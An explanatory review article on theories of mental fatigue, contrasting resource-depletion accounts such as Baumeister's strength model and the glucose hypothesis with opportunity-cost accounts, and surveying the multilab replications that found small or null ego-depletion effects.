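# Resource-depletion and opportunity-cost theories of mental fatigue

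## What a theory of mental fatigue has to explain

Mental fatigue is the tiredness, falling performance and unwillingness to continue that can follow sustained mental work, such as sitting a long exam, filling in tax forms or revising late into the night. Psychologists have studied it since about 1900 and still disagree about its cause. According to resource-depletion theories, mental effort uses up something in limited supply, and fatigue sets in as the supply runs low. According to opportunity-cost theories, fatigue can occur without anything running low, and it signals that the mind could be put to better use on something else.

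Psychologists developed both theories to explain fatigue in people. Whether either could also describe a language model depends on what is limited when a person tires. A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time and uses about the same amount of computation for each piece. It is hard to say what is limited in people, partly because "fatigue" refers to several things.

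### Feeling, performance and willingness

*The effects of intrinsic motivation on mental fatigue* (Herlambang, Cnossen and Taatgen, 2021) describes a feeling that follows long, demanding work, along with a typical drop in performance and a growing pull towards more rewarding activities. *The physiological nature of mental fatigue* (Russell, 2021) lists tiredness, reduced cognitive capacity "and/or" altered brain activation. The "and/or" is needed because these signs often do not occur together.

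In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 first-year university students each sat three versions of the SAT, the American college admission test, lasting three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours. The students felt more tired the longer they worked, yet their average scores were higher on the longer tests than on the shortest. An average can hide a slump in the final hour, so this doesn't prove that nobody's performance declined, but anyone who judged the students' tiredness by their scores would have wrongly concluded that the shortest test was the most tiring.

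Laboratory studies find the same split between feeling tired and performing worse. In the n-back, a standard task, a person watches a stream of letters and reports whether the current one matches the one that appeared n steps earlier. The task gets harder as n increases. In *Exploring associations of perceived mental fatigue and perceived energy with gait characteristics*, people felt more tired after 40 minutes of n-back, but their reaction times got shorter, though practice may have masked a decline. In *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, people felt tired after 32 minutes of a demanding task but performed no worse, and the feeling had not returned to its starting level 20 minutes after they stopped.

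Performance can also fall while motivation holds steady. The Stroop task asks people to name the ink colour of a word that spells out a different colour. In *Cognitive Fatigue Disrupts Explosive Performance and Vigilance in Trained Individuals*, people who did this task for half an hour were then slower and more prone to lapses on a test of sustained attention, but reported no detectable change in motivation. Willingness to continue follows a different pattern. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated their effort and discomfort during a taxing memory task. Effort ratings tended to fall and discomfort ratings to rise, and only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task.

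A theory may explain why people feel tired without explaining their performance scores, and an experiment that records only scores can't show how tired they felt. Few studies systematically collect people's reports of how tired they feel, which *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* (2026) criticizes.

### Sleepiness, boredom and tired muscles

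Mental fatigue differs from sleepiness, which is a pressure to fall asleep that sleep relieves. Mental fatigue can come on at eleven in the morning after a full night's sleep, and a quiet half hour may be enough to lift it. In *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*, Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015) had 18 volunteers solve Sudoku puzzles for two hours and tested them at intervals. The volunteers became much more tired, and their working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) got slightly worse. But they stayed alert. They pressed a button in response to a red triangle faster and faster as the session went on, and long blinks, a marker of drowsiness, did not become significantly more common.

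Boredom comes from work that offers too little. A bored person wants something new, while a mentally tired person may want to do nothing for a while. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) propose that boredom pushes a person to explore their surroundings and fatigue pushes them to rest. Experimenters struggle to separate the two because hours at one task tend to produce both. Gergelyfi's group recruited people who already played Sudoku for pleasure and measured fatigue on a different task from the one that caused it. The players' enjoyment still dropped, though the drop did not correlate significantly with their tiredness or their scores.

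Most metaphors for mental fatigue come from muscular fatigue, and the two feel surprisingly similar, according to *why our brain gives before our muscles even get tired*, a news article from the Brussels university VUB. But André, Audiffren and Baumeister (2019) point out in *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* that a muscle can reach a point where it stops working, and that nobody has shown this for the mind. This is awkward for any theory that pictures the tired mind as an empty tank, although the paper itself is friendly to resource theories.

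### Executive control

The mental work that tires people most tends to need executive control, the mental processes that hold a goal in mind, direct attention and override habits or impulses. The Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, is an almost pure test of these processes. Adults read so automatically that they have to suppress the word while remembering to name the ink color.

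André and colleagues distinguish executive control from the brain's other work by comparing two film viewers. One watches a film about animals in the wild, knowing that some easy questions will follow. The other watches a very sad film after being told to suppress all feeling and any outward sign of sadness. Both have to see the pictures and store them in memory, so the visual and memory areas of their brains should be about equally busy. Only the second viewer has to hold down an impulse throughout the film, and André and colleagues predict, from their model and not from an experiment, that the areas that exert control will be much more active in that viewer. Practice reduces the control a task requires. Experienced runners jog at an easy pace with hardly any effort, whereas a new skill takes a good deal of it.

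### The facts to be explained

In 1912 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike defined fatigue as "that diminution in efficiency which rest can cure", which Agrawal and colleagues quote with approval. This definition excludes brain injury, forgetting and gradual decline with age, because rest cures none of them. It also leaves out the feeling of fatigue. By Thorndike's definition, the students who felt worse but scored better on the long SAT were not fatigued, unless they kept their scores up by trying harder and so achieved less per unit of effort. Thorndike studied the feeling separately. In 1917 he had five people grade papers for four hours and rate how satisfying they found the work every 20 minutes, from 0 to 10. The data are available online from the University of Arizona.

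A theory of mental fatigue first has to explain why rest helps. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which William Helton and Paul Russell interrupted a vigilance task, where people watch for rare signals. People who rested during the interruption did best afterwards, and those who carried on with the task did worst. Others switched to a different task, and the less it had in common with the vigilance task, the more it helped. A theory should therefore also explain why changing tasks gives some of the benefit of rest.

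People also trade rest against money. In work from 2014 that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, Wouter Kool and Matthew Botvinick let people switch freely for an hour between three-back, which paid more, and one-back, which was close to a break. People did some of each, and the mix shifted when the experimenters changed the pay.

Hard tasks tire people more than easy ones. Agrawal and colleagues cite a six-hour experiment by Blain and others (2016) in which one group did one-back and a task whose rule switched once per block, while another did three-back and a task whose rule switched twelve times per block. Every half hour, everyone made some choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The group with the hard tasks increasingly chose the smaller, sooner sum, and the group with the easy tasks did not. Both groups maintained their performance on the main tasks equally well. Impulsive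 choices are an indirect sign of fatigue, so this interpretation assumes that tiredness caused them.

Reward can restore effort. In the experiment by Herlambang and colleagues, 28 students who liked Sudoku solved puzzles for three hours while a cartoon cat played in the corner of the screen. The session alternated between 13-minute blocks in which people could finish a puzzle and blocks in which the computer replaced it after every five entries. People grew steadily more tired through both kinds of block, but they performed better and looked at the cat less when they could finish a puzzle. Money has had a similar effect in other laboratories. When Boksem and colleagues offered it 20 minutes before the end of a long session, performance rose.

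Gergelyfi and colleagues doubt how much such results prove. If the reward appears only once people are tired, the experiment compares a fresh person with little at stake to a tired person with a lot at stake, and the money might have raised the fresh person's score just as much. So they offered 1, 10 or 50 points per correct answer at every stage. Bigger rewards improved accuracy overall but did not significantly slow its decline. The decline was small and there were only 18 volunteers, so the study could have missed a modest rescue effect. An earlier experiment by Herlambang's group also largely meets their objection, because it ran rewarded and unrewarded blocks throughout two and a half hours, and people kept up their performance in the rewarded ones. On balance, reward does seem to restore effort, and often performance, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it removes the tiredness.

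Last, a theory has to explain why some mental work does not tire people. Vision is among the brain's largest uses of glucose, the sugar that fuels it. Agrawal and colleagues argue that if burning fuel caused fatigue, recognising faces should be more tiring than multi-digit arithmetic, and the opposite seems true in everyday life. They offer no experiment to support this, but few people need a break from seeing after an hour of looking out of a train window.

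### One desk, a stack of paper and a better-paid job

People who say the mind is "limited" can mean quite different things. Suppose a clerk who writes reports has a desk with room for only one at a time. The size of her desk is a capacity, a limit on how much she can do at once that use does not reduce. It is the same at five o'clock as it was at nine, so it cannot by itself explain why she slows down in the afternoon.

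She also has 500 sheets of paper, and each report takes 20. The paper is a stock, a quantity that use reduces and that somebody must refill. After 25 reports she has to stop, whatever anyone offers her. She may hold back before then. With 60 sheets left and an important client due on Friday, she might turn down a routine report today but write it for double the fee. This is conservation, holding back effort to save a stock that is not yet exhausted.

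Now suppose that the reports earn her £20 an hour and a firm across the street offers £30. Her desk has not shrunk and her paper has not run out, but every hour on reports now costs her £30 in wages she could have earned. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and it acts as a price on her time. She can still write reports, but the price gives her a reason to stop, which disappears if the firm withdraws its offer or her own employer raises her pay to £35. The price exists only because her desk is too small for her to do both jobs at once. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point about minds, which can usually perform only one action at a time.

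Someone who sees the clerk put down her pen can't tell which limit made her stop. Raising her pay is a poor test, because it would get her writing again whether she had stopped because of a better offer or to save paper. For the same reason, the finding that reward restores effort is evidence against the idea that a tired mind has nothing left, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it is saving what remains.

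The literature's terms blur the difference between a capacity and a stock. André and colleagues use "limited capacity" to mean both a fixed number of processing units in the brain and the weakening of those units' connections through long or intense use. Only the fixed number is a capacity in the sense of a limit on how much can be processed at once. The strength of the connections behaves like a stock, since use reduces it and time restores it, even though nothing is consumed.

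According to the resource-depletion account, executive control draws on a stock that sustained effort lowers faster than the body can refill it. Fatigue results from the stock running low, and rest helps by letting it recover. This easily explains the effects of rest and hard tasks, and the account still has many supporters. Hod (2026), in *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks*, calls resource theory the dominant explanation of how errors build up in monotonous work. Vision is harder for the account to explain, unless the stock is something that executive control uses and seeing does not.

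The opportunity-cost account holds that executive control has a fixed capacity, so using it on one task means giving up the value of its best other use. Fatigue is the experience of this opportunity cost, or, in the words of Kurzban and colleagues quoted in *When do we experience effort?*, "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of going on. The account easily explains the effect of reward, because a larger reward for the present task offsets the opportunity cost. The effect of time is harder to explain, because Herlambang's students had much the same alternatives in their third hour of Sudoku as in their first, yet they were much more tired.

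## The claim that effort uses up a limited resource

The best-known form of the resource-depletion account began as a theory of willpower. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Roy Baumeister, Todd Heatherton and Dianne Tice reviewed research on how people lose control of themselves and noticed that self-control seemed to get worse with repeated use, much as a muscle tires. This idea became the strength model. Baumeister, Vohs and Tice (2007) set it out in *The Strength Model of Self-Control*, where they define self-control as the capacity to alter one's own responses to fit ideals, rules or long-term goals. It is the part of executive control that overrides impulses and habits, as when someone leaves the last biscuit or does the Stroop task.

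According to the model, every act of self-control draws on one stock and lowers it. When the stock is low, the next act of self-control goes worse, even if it is unrelated to the last. Rest slowly refills the stock.

The model's boldest claim is that different kinds of self-control draw on one resource, so refusing cake all afternoon should leave a person less patient in the evening. The model also implies that some mental work should not suffer after self-control. Baumeister and colleagues report that people who have just exerted self-control do about as well as others at rote memory, which is fairly automatic, and much worse at logical reasoning. They call this drop in performance ego depletion, a name that Baumeister and Vohs (2016) describe as a homage to Freud, who thought of the self as partly made of energy.

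### Two tasks in a row

Experimenters can't observe the resource directly, so they infer its level from two tasks done in sequence. One group starts with a task that needs self-control, and another starts with a similar task that doesn't. Both groups then do the same second task, which needs self-control but is otherwise unrelated to the first. If the group that started with the self-control task does worse on the second, the experimenters conclude that the first task used up some of a resource that both tasks share. The two tasks have to differ because someone who has just done a Stroop task might do better on another one through practice, or worse through boredom.

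This sequential-task design can also produce evidence against the model. If self-control worked more like a mental program that the first task switches on, people who had just used it should do better on the second task.

In *Self-Control as Limited Resource*, Muraven, Tice and Baumeister (1998) showed people an upsetting film. Those who tried to regulate their emotional response could not squeeze a handgrip for as long afterwards. The experimenters count this stamina as self-control because it requires resisting the urge to let go. In another of their studies, people who had suppressed a forbidden thought gave up quickly on unsolvable anagrams.

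The most famous experiment of this kind comes from *Ego Depletion* (1998), by Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Muraven and Tice. They asked 67 students to arrive hungry. Two groups sat in a room that smelled of fresh baking, in front of a bowl of chocolates and chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. One group could eat only the radishes, and the other ate the chocolate. A third group saw no food. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. This was impossible, and the experimenters timed how long people kept trying. The radish group gave up after about 8 minutes, the chocolate group after about 19 and the no-food group after about 21.

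Since the chocolate eaters lasted nearly as long as people who had seen no food, the smell, the wait and the snack can't explain much. The radish group differed in having to leave the chocolate alone and eat something they didn't want. According to the strength model, this used up some of their self-control. They may also have been annoyed, or have felt that they had already done their share for the experimenter. Giving up early on an impossible puzzle isn't obviously a failure of self-control either, since it could be a sensible decision.

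Baumeister and colleagues have answers to some of these alternative explanations. In a later study, telling people that they had succeeded or failed at self-control made no discernible difference to ego depletion, so a loss of confidence is an unlikely cause. They also argue against the idea that people feel they have done enough, because participants who had already exerted self-control put up with more boredom on a second task than those who hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because sitting through something dull may take less initiative than stopping it.

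### The stock in numbers

Suppose a woman has a reserve of 100 units. A minute of self-control drains 2 of them, and a minute of rest puts 1 back, up to the limit of 100. As long as the reserve neither overflows nor empties along the way,

stock = 100 − 2 × (minutes of effort) + 1 × (minutes of rest).

Half an hour of effort takes her from 100 to 40. A ten-minute break brings her back only to 50, and full recovery takes an hour. If she alternates 20 minutes of effort with 20 minutes of rest, she begins her stretches of effort at 100, 80, 60 and 40, and has nothing left after the fourth. If she rested 20 minutes for every 10 minutes of effort, she could go on all day.

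Suppose a person has 100 units of a mental resource, and suppressing an impulse takes 60 of them. If the units are a capacity, she can't do another task that needs 60 at the same time, but all 100 are free again as soon as she stops. Tasks then interfere only when they overlap, so it makes no difference how long she worked earlier or whether she has had a break. If the units are a stock that effort uses up, both matter. Christie and Schrater (2015) argue in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* that theories in which the mind has a limited bandwidth but nothing that runs down have trouble explaining how fatigue builds up over time.

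If self-control works like a muscle, practice should strengthen it. In the numerical example, practice would enlarge the reserve or slow its drain. Baumeister and colleagues report that people who practised small acts of self-control every day, such as improving their posture or using their non-dominant hand for simple tasks, later performed better in laboratory tests. They concede that such training has worked inconsistently.

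The model still needs a rule for how the level of the stock affects behaviour. If people carried on until the stock was empty, they would show no sign of depletion until the end, which fits the radish experiment badly. If the radish group spent five minutes resisting the chocolate at 2 units a minute, they would have used 10 units. They should then have lasted 45 minutes at the puzzles, and the group that saw no food should have lasted 50. The two groups actually lasted 8 and 21 minutes.

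Changing the numbers doesn't help much. If people with a full reserve of 100 units run out after 21 minutes of puzzles, the puzzles must use nearly 5 units a minute. The radish group must then have started the puzzles with only about 40 units, so a few minutes near a bowl of chocolate had used up 60% of their self-control. Few people lose all self-control within fifteen minutes of turning down a biscuit. Either ego depletion has little to do with a reserve, or people stop well before the reserve is gone.

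### Whether the stock is blood sugar

For about ten years, the strength model did not specify what the limited resource was. Gailliot, Baumeister, DeWall and colleagues (2007), in *Self-control relies on glucose as a limited energy source*, proposed that it was blood glucose. They reported that acts of self-control lowered blood glucose, and that people with low glucose after a first task did poorly on a second. They also found that a sugary drink between the tasks counteracted the impairment, but artificially sweetened lemonade, which contains no glucose, did not.

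Thinking can run short of fuel, since people whose blood sugar falls far below normal do worse on many mental tasks, including the Stroop task. But Christie and Schrater note that the falls in blood sugar measured during demanding mental work are much smaller than those that impair thinking. Kurzban (2010), in *Does the Brain Consume Additional Glucose during Self-Control Tasks?*, argued that the glucose proposal requires a self-control task to lower glucose both more than a comparable control task does and below its level before the task. He thought the first requirement was unlikely to be met. He found the evidence on the second mixed, and thought it unlikely to hold for people who hadn't recently fasted.

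Mental effort uses very little extra energy. In a blog post, *Glucose Is Not Willpower Fuel* (2011), Kurzban calculated that if exerting willpower doubled the brain's energy use, it would take an extra third of a calorie a minute. Most real tasks raise the whole brain's energy use by only 1% to 10%, according to Ampel, Muraven and McNay (2018), in *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy*. Even at 10%, half an hour of effort would use about one extra calorie, the amount in a quarter of a gram of sugar.

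Ampel and colleagues nonetheless offer the strongest defence of part of the glucose proposal. They argue that both sides measured the wrong thing, because glucose in the blood and glucose in the brain form separate pools, and a busy region of the brain can run low while the blood level stays steady. One experiment put young rats in either a three-armed maze or a four-armed one, which is harder to keep track of. Glucose in the hippocampus, a region that such mazes depend on, fell by 11% in the easier maze and by more than 30% in the harder one. A dose of glucose reversed the larger drop and improved the rats' performance. Mental effort may therefore use very little glucose in total and still cause a shortage in one region of the brain.

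The rat findings support the claim that mental work can deplete brain glucose, but they do little for the strength model. The rats' glucose fell only in the hippocampus, not even in neighbouring regions, whereas the strength model needs a single resource shared by tasks as different as resisting food, solving puzzles, controlling emotion and squeezing a handgrip. The shortage was also brief. In a second experiment with young rats, hippocampal glucose was back to normal within 5 to 10 minutes of the end of the maze. Ampel and colleagues say that nobody has directly measured brain glucose during a self-control task, and that no study of this kind has tested performance on a later task. They also find no evidence that self-control uses more glucose than memory, attention or other kinds of thinking. This is a considerable concession, since Muraven was one of the model's originators. If every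 kind of thinking drains glucose, the "neutral" task in the sequential design drains it too.

Vision poses a related problem for the glucose proposal because it uses a great deal of glucose and hardly tires anyone. Kurzban, Duckworth, Kable and colleagues (2013) raised this objection in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, writing that if glucose were the constraint, "seeing would feel effortful". Ampel and colleagues reply that a feeling of effort need not match fuel use, and that strong visual stimulation does lower glucose in the visual cortex. In mice, a new image lowers it, but the same image shown again does not. This reply weakens the glucose proposal as a theory of fatigue, because if looking at things drains local glucose without tiring people, a local drain of glucose is not enough to cause tiredness.

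The evidence from sugary drinks has not held up well either. In *Wontpower*, another of his blog posts, Kurzban describes experiments by Daniel Molden and colleagues in which people did a self-control task, then swished a solution containing either sugar or an artificial sweetener around their mouths without swallowing it. Only the sugar solution improved their performance on the next task. Since nobody swallowed it, the sugar can't have worked by refuelling the brain. *Cognitive Reserve?*, a 2024 review, suggests that the taste signals that more fuel is on its way. Some experimenters have failed to find the effect, and Ampel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which glucose did not reduce ego depletion.

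The original results also seem too consistent. All nine studies in the 2007 paper supported the proposal. If each had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance of all nine succeeding would have been 1 in 512, so some failed studies may have gone unpublished. Vadillo and colleagues (2016) examined the spread of significance levels across the published experiments, which can reveal selective reporting, and found the evidence weak. They advised researchers and policymakers not to draw conclusions yet about glucose and self-control.

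### Stopping before the stock is empty

Defenders of the strength model now say that people hold back long before they have nothing left. The idea predates the dispute over glucose. In 2007 Baumeister and colleagues compared people who have used up some of their self-control to athletes who save their strength once they begin to tire. They cited experiments by Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley (2006) in which people who expected to need self-control later cut back more on the current task than people who expected nothing further. Holding back also helps the model explain why paying people for good performance counteracts ego depletion, since people who are saving what remains may still use it if the reward is large enough.

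If people conserve the resource, the first task in the radish experiment could also have cut persistence sharply without using up most of it. Suppose that people always keep 50 of their 100 units for the rest of the day. Someone who comes fresh to the puzzles can use 50 units, which at 2 a minute last 25 minutes. Someone who has just used 30 units on another task can use only 20, which last 10 minutes. That is a 60% drop in persistence, about the same as the experiment's difference between 21 minutes and 8. The first task would still have to use 30 units, which is a lot for a few minutes of eating radishes.

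Baumeister and Vohs went further in 2016. In their version, the brain and its associated psychological systems monitor energy use and cut back whenever the rate is unsustainable, even if plenty remains. People will still draw on a low stock if the demands are exceptional, the task matters enough, or they will soon be able to replenish it. The last condition could explain the mouth rinse, since a taste of sugar may signal a coming meal. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, Baumeister and Vohs don't think that self-control literally uses up the brain's glucose.

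The version of the theory in which people conserve the resource is more believable than the original, but harder to test. If people do worse on the second task, conservation can explain it, and if they do just as well, the explanation can be that the task was important enough to use the resource on. The theory can fit either result unless there is an independent estimate of how much of the resource is left, how much people want to keep and how much the task matters to them.

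### Whether an unidentified resource can explain anything

Schüttengruber and Freund (2022), in *The Role of Subjective Expectations for Exhaustion and Recovery*, object that it is unclear which resource these models refer to. Calories can measure the energy used in a run, they say, but beyond physical energy the idea of a resource remains mostly undefined. They also cite experiments in which people led to believe that willpower is unlimited showed fewer signs of exhaustion than people led to believe that it runs out. A belief can't replenish a resource, but it could change how much of it a person is willing to use, so the idea that people conserve the resource can also explain this finding.

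A theory can be useful before anyone knows what the thing it describes is made of. Gregor Mendel worked out the rules by which pea plants pass on their traits decades before anyone knew what a gene was, and he could test those rules by counting peas and comparing the ratio with his prediction. The strength model offers no comparable test. The 100 units, the drain of 2 and the refill of 1 are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates or shown that they are the same for dieting as for keeping one's temper. If the only evidence that a woman's stock is low is that she gave up early, the low stock doesn't explain why she gave up.

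The resource theory does make one prediction that goes beyond redescribing the result. Suppose two people start a second task with 70 units of the resource each. One gets no reward and stops after using 20, which leaves 50. The other gets a generous reward and uses 60, which leaves 10. If a third task then comes as a surprise, the rewarded person should do much worse on it. There is no reason to expect this if the reward merely makes the second task worth doing. Baumeister and colleagues report this pattern in work by Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley, where people who exerted themselves on the second task were severely impaired on a third that they hadn't anticipated.

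This is the best evidence for the strength model, because it suggests that effort impairs later performance even when people are willing to make it. But it comes from the group that developed the model, and it depends on the sequential-task design, whose basic effect later replications have called into question. People who have worked hard on what they thought was the last task may also resent being asked to do another.

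The most direct test would be to push someone until no reward could restore their self-control. Baumeister and colleagues believe that such a point exists, but wrote in 2007 that practical and ethical limits had kept them from showing it in the laboratory. André and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet shown it.

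## What the replications of ego depletion found

Hundreds of published experiments support the strength model. Nearly all of them used two short tasks in a row. Since about 2014 psychologists have argued about how far to trust these results. They disagree mostly about the size of the effect, so they need a measure that works across handgrip, anagram and reaction-time tasks.

The usual measure is the effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). Suppose people persist at a puzzle for 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If people who have just resisted a bowl of chocolates average 17 minutes, d is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6.

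In 2010 Martin Hagger and three colleagues pooled the published ego depletion experiments in a meta-analysis. It covered 198 tests from 83 studies, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, and found an average effect size (d) of 0.62. If that figure were right and scores followed a bell curve, a person who had just exerted self-control would do worse than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 67% of the time. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* gives a narrow margin of error, from 0.57 to 0.67, which accounts for chance but not for unpublished experiments.

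### Correcting for missing experiments

Journals prefer positive results, and researchers often don't write up experiments that find no effect. The resulting distortion, called publication bias, matters most for small experiments. With 30 people in each group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.52 to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. If journals printed only significant results, every published experiment of that size would report an effect of at least 0.52, even if the true effect were zero.

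Evan Carter and Michael McCullough looked for this distortion in the 2010 data. Small experiments are noisier than large ones, but noise alone shouldn't make their average effect bigger. If it is bigger, some small experiments that found little are probably missing. One correction is to draw a line through the results, from the least precise experiments to the most precise, and extend it to an imaginary experiment with no sampling error. After such corrections, Carter and McCullough could no longer show an effect meaningfully different from zero, and with one method the sign flipped, as *Cognitive Reserve?* notes. In 2015 they and two colleagues ran a new meta-analysis with stricter entry rules that included unpublished studies. They found a reliable effect only where the second task was a standardised test.

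In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay he wrote after a favourable replication in 2025, Baumeister argues against the charge that luck and selection produced the effect. He says that chance results should fall equally in both directions, yet almost nobody has reported that people do better when depleted. But if researchers tend to publish only what the theory predicts, chance results in the other direction go unpublished, and we would expect a one-sided literature. There is evidence of such selection. In *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, Miyake and Carruth (2023) cite a survey in which ego depletion researchers admitted to a high rate of questionable practices, especially selective reporting of outcomes.

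Still, a bias correction relies on assumptions about unpublished experiments, and it can correct too much. A better way to settle the size of the effect is to run a new experiment that is preregistered and large enough to detect a small difference. In preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they look at the data, which stops them from trying several analyses and reporting the most flattering one.

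### Three studies in many laboratories

Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. Words appeared on a screen, and the comparison group pressed a key whenever a word contained the letter "e". The depletion group did the same but had to hold back if the "e" was next to another vowel. Everyone then did an interference task, picking the odd digit out of three while ignoring its position. The effect size was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. All but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect, but only three found an effect distinguishable from zero, and in one of those it was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

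Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, chose a pair of tasks that had recently produced an effect of 0.48 in a preregistered experiment. In 12 laboratories, 1,775 people did a Stroop task of 256 trials. Three-quarters of the words clashed with their ink colour for the depletion group, and none did for the comparison group. Both groups then did the antisaccade task, in which a sign flashes on one side of the screen and a letter appears for a tenth of a second on the other, so people have to resist looking at the flash. The depletion group made slightly more errors and was slightly slower. Both differences were small (d = 0.10) and barely statistically significant.

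The figure of 0.16 that some accounts give for this study is the effect on reaction times, which rose to that level after Dang's group dropped 340 people whose error rates were no better than guessing. They had not planned this exclusion in advance. The effect on errors, their main measure, stayed at 0.10. The exclusion is reasonable, but 0.10 is the safer figure.

The largest of the three studies, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), had 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Kathleen Vohs, who had helped to develop the strength model, led it with Brandon Schmeichel. The team asked experts on depletion to propose suitable tasks. To keep their own hopes from influencing the result, they had a colleague who had not worked on depletion switch the labels on the columns of results, and outside statisticians ran the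 main analysis before Vohs and Schmeichel saw any data.

Twenty of the laboratories had people cross out every "e" on a printed page for seven minutes. For another eight minutes, the comparison group did the same on a new page while the depletion group followed a harder rule that depended on the neighbouring vowels. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures, some of them impossible, much as in the radish experiment. In the other sixteen laboratories, people wrote for five minutes about a recent trip, and the depletion group had to avoid the letters A and N. Both groups then estimated answers to questions such as how many seeds a watermelon contains.

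The combined effect was 0.06 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.14. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the two groups' curves overlap by about 98%. Someone from the depletion group would do worse than someone from the comparison group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. On the tracing task, the depletion group gave up after an average of about 16 and a half minutes, 27 seconds sooner than the comparison group. In the original radish experiment, the gap was over ten minutes. The laboratories stopped everyone at 20 minutes, which may have hidden some of the difference but is unlikely to have hidden ten minutes of it.

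Vohs's statisticians also compared how well the data fitted an effect of zero and an effect of about 0.30, a rough compromise between the estimates of 0.62 in 2010 and 0.04 in 2016. The data were 4.4 times as likely if the effect is zero. This is evidence against an effect of 0.30 but not against a tiny one, since a true effect of 0.08 would fit the data at least as well as zero does.

### Whether the tests were fair

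Defenders of the strength model say the 2016 study was a poor test. Baumeister recalls that Hagger's team turned down every procedure he suggested because they wanted something quick that a computer could run. He and Vohs had approved the task the team chose, but in Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* they say they meant only "Sure, go ahead". They object that the task gave participants nothing to override, because they had not first built up a habit of responding to every "e".

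Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), replying to Baumeister and Vohs's *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, argue that people under time pressure do feel an urge to respond to any "e", and that earlier experimenters had used similar tasks without a habit-forming stage. However, participants' fatigue ratings support the defenders of ego depletion. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pooled the data and found that the depletion group felt barely more tired than the comparison group (d = 0.07), so the task could not show what tiredness does to people.

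This defence would also discard much of the older evidence. Hagger and Chatzisarantis point out that their tasks lasted about as long as those in many earlier experiments that had reported depletion, including the one they copied. If a few minutes of spotting letters is too mild to deplete anybody, it is hard to see how experiments of similar length found an average effect fifteen times as large as the replication's.

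The 2021 studies also answered much of the objection. Vohs's group restored the habit-forming stage, and their depletion groups found the work far more effortful than the comparison groups did (d = 1.64) and somewhat more tiring (d = 0.24). Dang's incongruent Stroop task was tiring to a similar degree (d = 0.26). Baumeister maintains that genuine failures, in which experimenters create the depleted state but its usual effects don't follow, are rare. Judging by participants' ratings, these two studies come close to genuine failures, though a defender could fairly say that slightly more tiredness should have only a small effect.

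In the writing task, people rated avoiding the letters A and N as much harder than ordinary writing (d = 3.09), yet their estimates afterwards were no worse (d = 0.01). This would be strong evidence against the model if the estimation task needed self-control, but Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, doubt that guessing the number of seeds in a watermelon does. They add that an answer earns points for being close to what a small reference group said, whether or not it is right. These criticisms are fair, so it is reasonable to set aside the sixteen laboratories that used this task. In the other twenty, the effect on persistence and number of attempts combined was 0.12, which was not quite statistically significant, and the effect on persistence alone was 0.15.

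Englert and Bertrams also suspect that crossing out letters for 15 minutes bored the comparison group, who then needed self-control to put up with it, so that both groups ended up depleted. That is possible, but the comparison tasks in the experiments that did report depletion were dull too, so boredom should have hidden the effect there as well.

In an analysis they had not fully planned in advance, Vohs and colleagues found a larger depletion effect in people who said that the first task had tired them more. Defenders can take this to mean that the theory holds when the first task actually depletes people. But people gave these ratings after the second task, so those who had struggled with the puzzles or given up on them may have decided in retrospect that they must have been tired. Comparing only the people who felt tired also undoes the random assignment, because people worn out by the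 easy letter-crossing task may be more likely to have slept badly, for example, than people worn out by the hard version.

The ratings that predict worse performance also differ between datasets. When Dang reanalysed the 2016 data, people in the depletion group who reported more effort did worse on the second task, but feeling more tired made no significant difference. In Vohs's data, tiredness mattered but effort did not. When researchers test several ratings, one will sometimes be significant by chance. Dang also describes a meta-analysis in which he left out studies with ineffective depleting tasks and still found a medium effect after correcting for publication bias. That result depends on how the ineffective tasks were identified, because dropping tasks for producing small effects would raise the average.

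The 2021 study excluded 30% of its participants under rules fixed in advance, mostly for making too many errors on the letter task, not being native speakers or using their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, which was statistically significant but practically the same as the 0.06 found with the exclusions. Baumeister complains that the journal's editor made the team bury the significant result in an online supplement, but the paper's abstract reports it.

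### Beliefs about willpower

Another possibility is that only some people become depleted, and averaging over everyone hides the effect. In 2010 Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton reported that people who believed willpower was limited did worse on a Stroop task after a depleting task, while people who thought it unlimited did not. One psychologist called this "the biggest bombshell" against the strength model, because people's beliefs about a resource shouldn't determine how much of it they have.

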